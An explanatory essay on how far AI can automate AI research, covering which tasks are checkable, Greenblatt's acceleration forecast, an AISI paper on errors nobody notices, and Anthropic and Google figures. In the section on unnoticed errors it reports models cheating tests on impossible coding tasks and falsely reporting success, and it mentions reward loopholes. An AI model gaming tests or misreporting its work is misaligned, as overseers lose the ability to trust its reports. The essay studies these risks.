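A programmer can usually fix a program that fails a test on an empty list by changing a few lines. An objection that the data are unrepresentative identifies a fault just as clearly, but fixing it may require new data, new experiments and a different main claim. The agents had the time and money for such repairs. Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' failures on poor judgement and a lack of creative problem solving, though some co-authors think the agents had become locked into their early conclusions.

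If an agent can't repair a paper, a developer could still run many agents independently and have the reviewer choose the best result. The two agents each used roughly $1,200 in credits, so if one attempt in 100 produces a good paper, a hundred attempts would cost about $120,000, plus GPUs. The reviewer would also have to accept far fewer than 1% of the bad papers.

It is unclear whether the AI reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones. It never accepted a draft, and it was right each time, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. GPT-5.4 behaved this way in SoundnessBench when given strict instructions. Researchers would have to test the reviewer on good papers as well as bad ones to find out.

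Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open questions. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred ways of answering the questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study's design. The agents also had no option to report finding nothing worth publishing. Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the researchers could not test its strongest model.

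### Which research tasks are easy to check

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of AI development depends on open questions like these and how much on improving a well-defined score. The table sorts the main kinds of work roughly from easiest to hardest to check, and its prices are also rough.

| Task | Check | Price of a check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing faster chip code | Time it and compare its output with a trusted version | Seconds to minutes of computing | Untested inputs |
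| Debugging | Reproduce the fault and show that the fix removes it | Minutes, or a medium-sized training run | Bugs that nobody has noticed |
| Tuning at small scale | Train a small model and measure it | Minutes to hours on a few GPUs | Results may not hold for large models |
| Selecting data | Train on the data and run benchmarks | Hours to days of training | Flaws that the benchmarks miss |
| Planning large training runs | Carry out the run | Weeks on thousands of GPUs | Too few runs to separate causes |
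| Choosing directions | Ask experts, or do the research | Minutes for an opinion, months for a result | Experts disagree |
| Judging whether a model is safe | Indirect tests | Varies widely | Tests may miss what matters |

AlphaEvolve's results at Google show that agents can already write faster chip code. In an April 2026 essay, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, describes a similar check for whole experiments. If a researcher specifies an experiment precisely, an agent can write a fast version and compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be right. Full-size training runs are harder, because testing a change takes expensive experiments and some changes that save time also affect how well the model learns.

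Bugs are often easy to confirm once found. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that companies could plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward a model for finding it. He expects that an agent could often demonstrate a real bug with little compute, though some demonstrations need the full system of many connected machines.

Tuning at small scale has a clear score that shows partial progress. A researcher who wants to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. Greenblatt adds that improvements in machine learning can usually be combined without interfering. But a score doesn't provide ideas, and when Greenblatt had agents improve something already well optimised, they relied mostly on small adjustments and made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days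 to a little over a week.

A developer can compare two sets of training text by training a small model on each. Greenblatt credits most of the improvement in the text used for initial training to such research and to laborious filtering, and very little to experts writing new text. The practice tasks used in reinforcement learning are harder to check. A task may contain a loophole that lets the model earn the reward without doing the work, and Greenblatt thinks it is unclear how much harm such flaws do if many tasks have them. Poor choice of data was also one of the main faults in the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote.

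A company can measure the result of a large training run fairly well, but only by paying for the run. Greenblatt thinks decisions about large experiments are probably the least checkable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few tries. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that people who supervise large runs rely on rules of thumb and intervene as problems arise. A company can get more tries by training smaller models, though these perform somewhat worse. Greenblatt sees this as one reason the price per token of the leading models has risen so little since GPT-4.

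The evidence on how well models choose research directions is mixed. Models did little better than chance at judging proposals in TASTE. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, although Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Models are doing better at smaller decisions, though they could choose each step sensibly in a project that was not worth starting. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

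Judging safety comes last because a reliable check may not be possible on any budget. A developer can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to cause one.

### Greenblatt's case for a large speed-up

Greenblatt argues that AI research is fairly easy to verify, and that this could let AI systems speed it up. Companies can train models on thousands of small research tasks with measurable results, and he expects much of the skill to carry over to decisions that are harder to check. His median estimate is that once AI systems match the top human experts at AI research, a single year will bring four or five years of progress. He expects AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031.

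His April essay describes what agents can already do when their work is easy to check. He had agents work on two very large software projects, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was low quality. An agent in such a project can write tests, work until the program passes them, and then improve the tests. If the agent makes a bad decision, later results usually reveal the mistake before it does lasting damage.

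Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that an agent can check as it works, such as with a test suite, from tasks that only a developer can check during training or evaluation, such as with an answer key. He finds that performance drops much more between these two groups than between developer-checkable tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers another explanation, which is that these large software projects are also easy to divide among many workers who know little about the whole.

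Few parts of current AI research are both easy and cheap to check, and Greenblatt expects very high AI performance on those parts alone to speed up research only moderately. His case for a massive speed-up depends on AI either becoming "wildly" superhuman at such work, so that small experiments could produce improvements that now require large ones, or getting better at the other parts of AI research.

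The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that training on small tasks teaches a model to find new ways of thinking about a problem. His example is scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data. They made later models much better, but to find them, researchers had to decide what to investigate and plot, and then wait much longer for confirmation than they would when trying to lower a small model's error. Greenblatt replies that machine learning depends less on deep ideas than mathematics does, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thinks models mainly lack practical intuition about experiments, and that training can improve this intuition.

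Greenblatt's attempts to automate small safety projects show how large this gap still was in April. The agents' poor judgement was the biggest obstacle, and he often compensated by having them do a project far more thoroughly, including much low-value work. Extra inference compute can therefore replace some judgement, but inefficiently.

### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute are less confident about research that people can't check well. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next one is safe, and argue that it could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

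Crisp tasks have clear criteria, and fuzzy tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a picture, for example, even if they can't define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people consistently misjudge. Training an agent to satisfy people on these tasks removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss, much as best-of-n selects answers that exploit the flaws in a reward model.

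Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors by existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They accept that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to become harder as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

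Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion when researchers combine them. Suppose a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and ten correctly reported studies each halve the odds that it is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is still a 10% chance, given the results, that this assumption is false and the studies are worthless. The risk is then about 5%, fifty times higher.

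In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. With a sufficiently powerful AI system, researchers may discover the mistake only when it causes a catastrophe.

Greenblatt agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that AI capabilities research has fast, measurable feedback. They disagree more about how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that are harder to check. Greenblatt notes that models have improved greatly since GPT-4 even in areas that are hard to verify. Bowkis and colleagues respond to a similar argument that people can judge writing quite well, so direct feedback is enough to explain why models' writing has improved. They therefore think this improvement gives little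 reason to expect sound judgement on tasks where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

To settle this, they suggest testing agents on work that only experts can judge, and on finished research that the model has not seen. The study by Kirgis and colleagues comes close to such a test. Its agents did not invent positive results, and the main agent caught all five cases in which subagents misreported something. The agents' most damaging errors were in judgement, and the AI reviewers noticed many of them, so the study provides little evidence of errors that nobody notices. But its graders had spent months on the same questions, unlike most people who will review AI-written research.

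Both sides could be right about the part they emphasise. If so, AI would speed up capabilities work more than safety work, as Chan and colleagues warn.

### How the slow part limits the whole

Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of research work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes $(1-f)+f/s$ years, so the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

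Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe how the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the speedup of the whole. According to The Next Web, Anthropic applies the law to its own work, where human review of code has become the constraint.

| Share sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
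| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If 80% of the work is sped up a hundredfold, the remaining 20% takes 96% of the total time. Making the fast part another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 5.0. A reliable, cheap check that allowed another tenth of the work to be sped up a hundredfold would raise it from 4.8 to 9.2. At that stage, a company gains far more from finding new ways to check research than from spending more inference compute on work it can already check.

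The formula leaves out the time people spend reviewing what AI produces. If reviewing a piece of AI work takes a tenth as long as doing it used to take, the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.5 when AI does 80% of the work, and from 16.8 to 6.5 when it does 95%. The more of the work AI does, the more an unreliable check reduces the speed-up.

Computing time also limits $s$. If a researcher spends an eight-hour day on an experiment and half an hour of that is training, an agent that does everything else instantly is only 16 times as fast. More or faster GPUs would raise this limit, but they cost money no matter how fast the agent is.

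The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the mix of work as fixed. If small experiments became a hundred times faster, researchers would probably run more of them and rely less on large ones. Greenblatt imagines an extreme case in which AI does easily checked tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people but is no better than today at anything else. If such tasks were 80% of the work, the formula would limit research to five times its original speed. But Greenblatt expects a massive acceleration in this case, through some route very different from the one that drives progress now.

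Economists often use a formula that allows for such a shift. It assumes that each 1% increase in the amount of checkable work raises total output by $f$ percent, which gives a speed-up of $s^f$. If 80% of the work becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is about 40, instead of 4.8. Which figure is more accurate depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Many small experiments can partly replace a large one if their results correlate well with the large one's, but no number of faster chip programs can replace a judgement about whether a model is safe.

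Speeding up research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since part of today's progress comes from companies using more compute each year. Greenblatt estimates that making five years of progress in one year would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic improvements, because there would be too little time to build more data centres.

### What companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track the share of AI research that AI performs. According to company figures in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

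Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The index therefore depends on an LLM judge, with the weaknesses such judges have elsewhere.

The 26% can't simply replace $f$ in the formula, because people still supervise the work Claude leads and save time on work it doesn't lead. If that 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. A doubling could come from making half of the work about a hundred times as fast, or 90% of it 2.25 times as fast. Since Claude at least collaborates on nearly all the work but leads only a quarter, a modest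 speed-up of most of the work seems more likely than a huge speed-up of half.

Figures for employee productivity need similar care. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by a fourfold gain. On one reading, AI benefits the company as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour without it. That would still not make research four times as fast. If staff work takes up two thirds of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, making staff four times as fast only doubles the project's overall speed.

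According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Google and Anthropic count different things, so the 88% figure doesn't necessarily put Google far behind. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude even if a person gives the instructions and supervises, and Google may well count the same task as needing a person.

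Neither company's figure measures how much time researchers spend on the parts that are hard to check. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their time, which would come closer. Giving outside evaluators access has not settled the question so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, as the company had said, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. The redactions covered most of what METR had found informative, so other researchers can't check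 its conclusions against that evidence.
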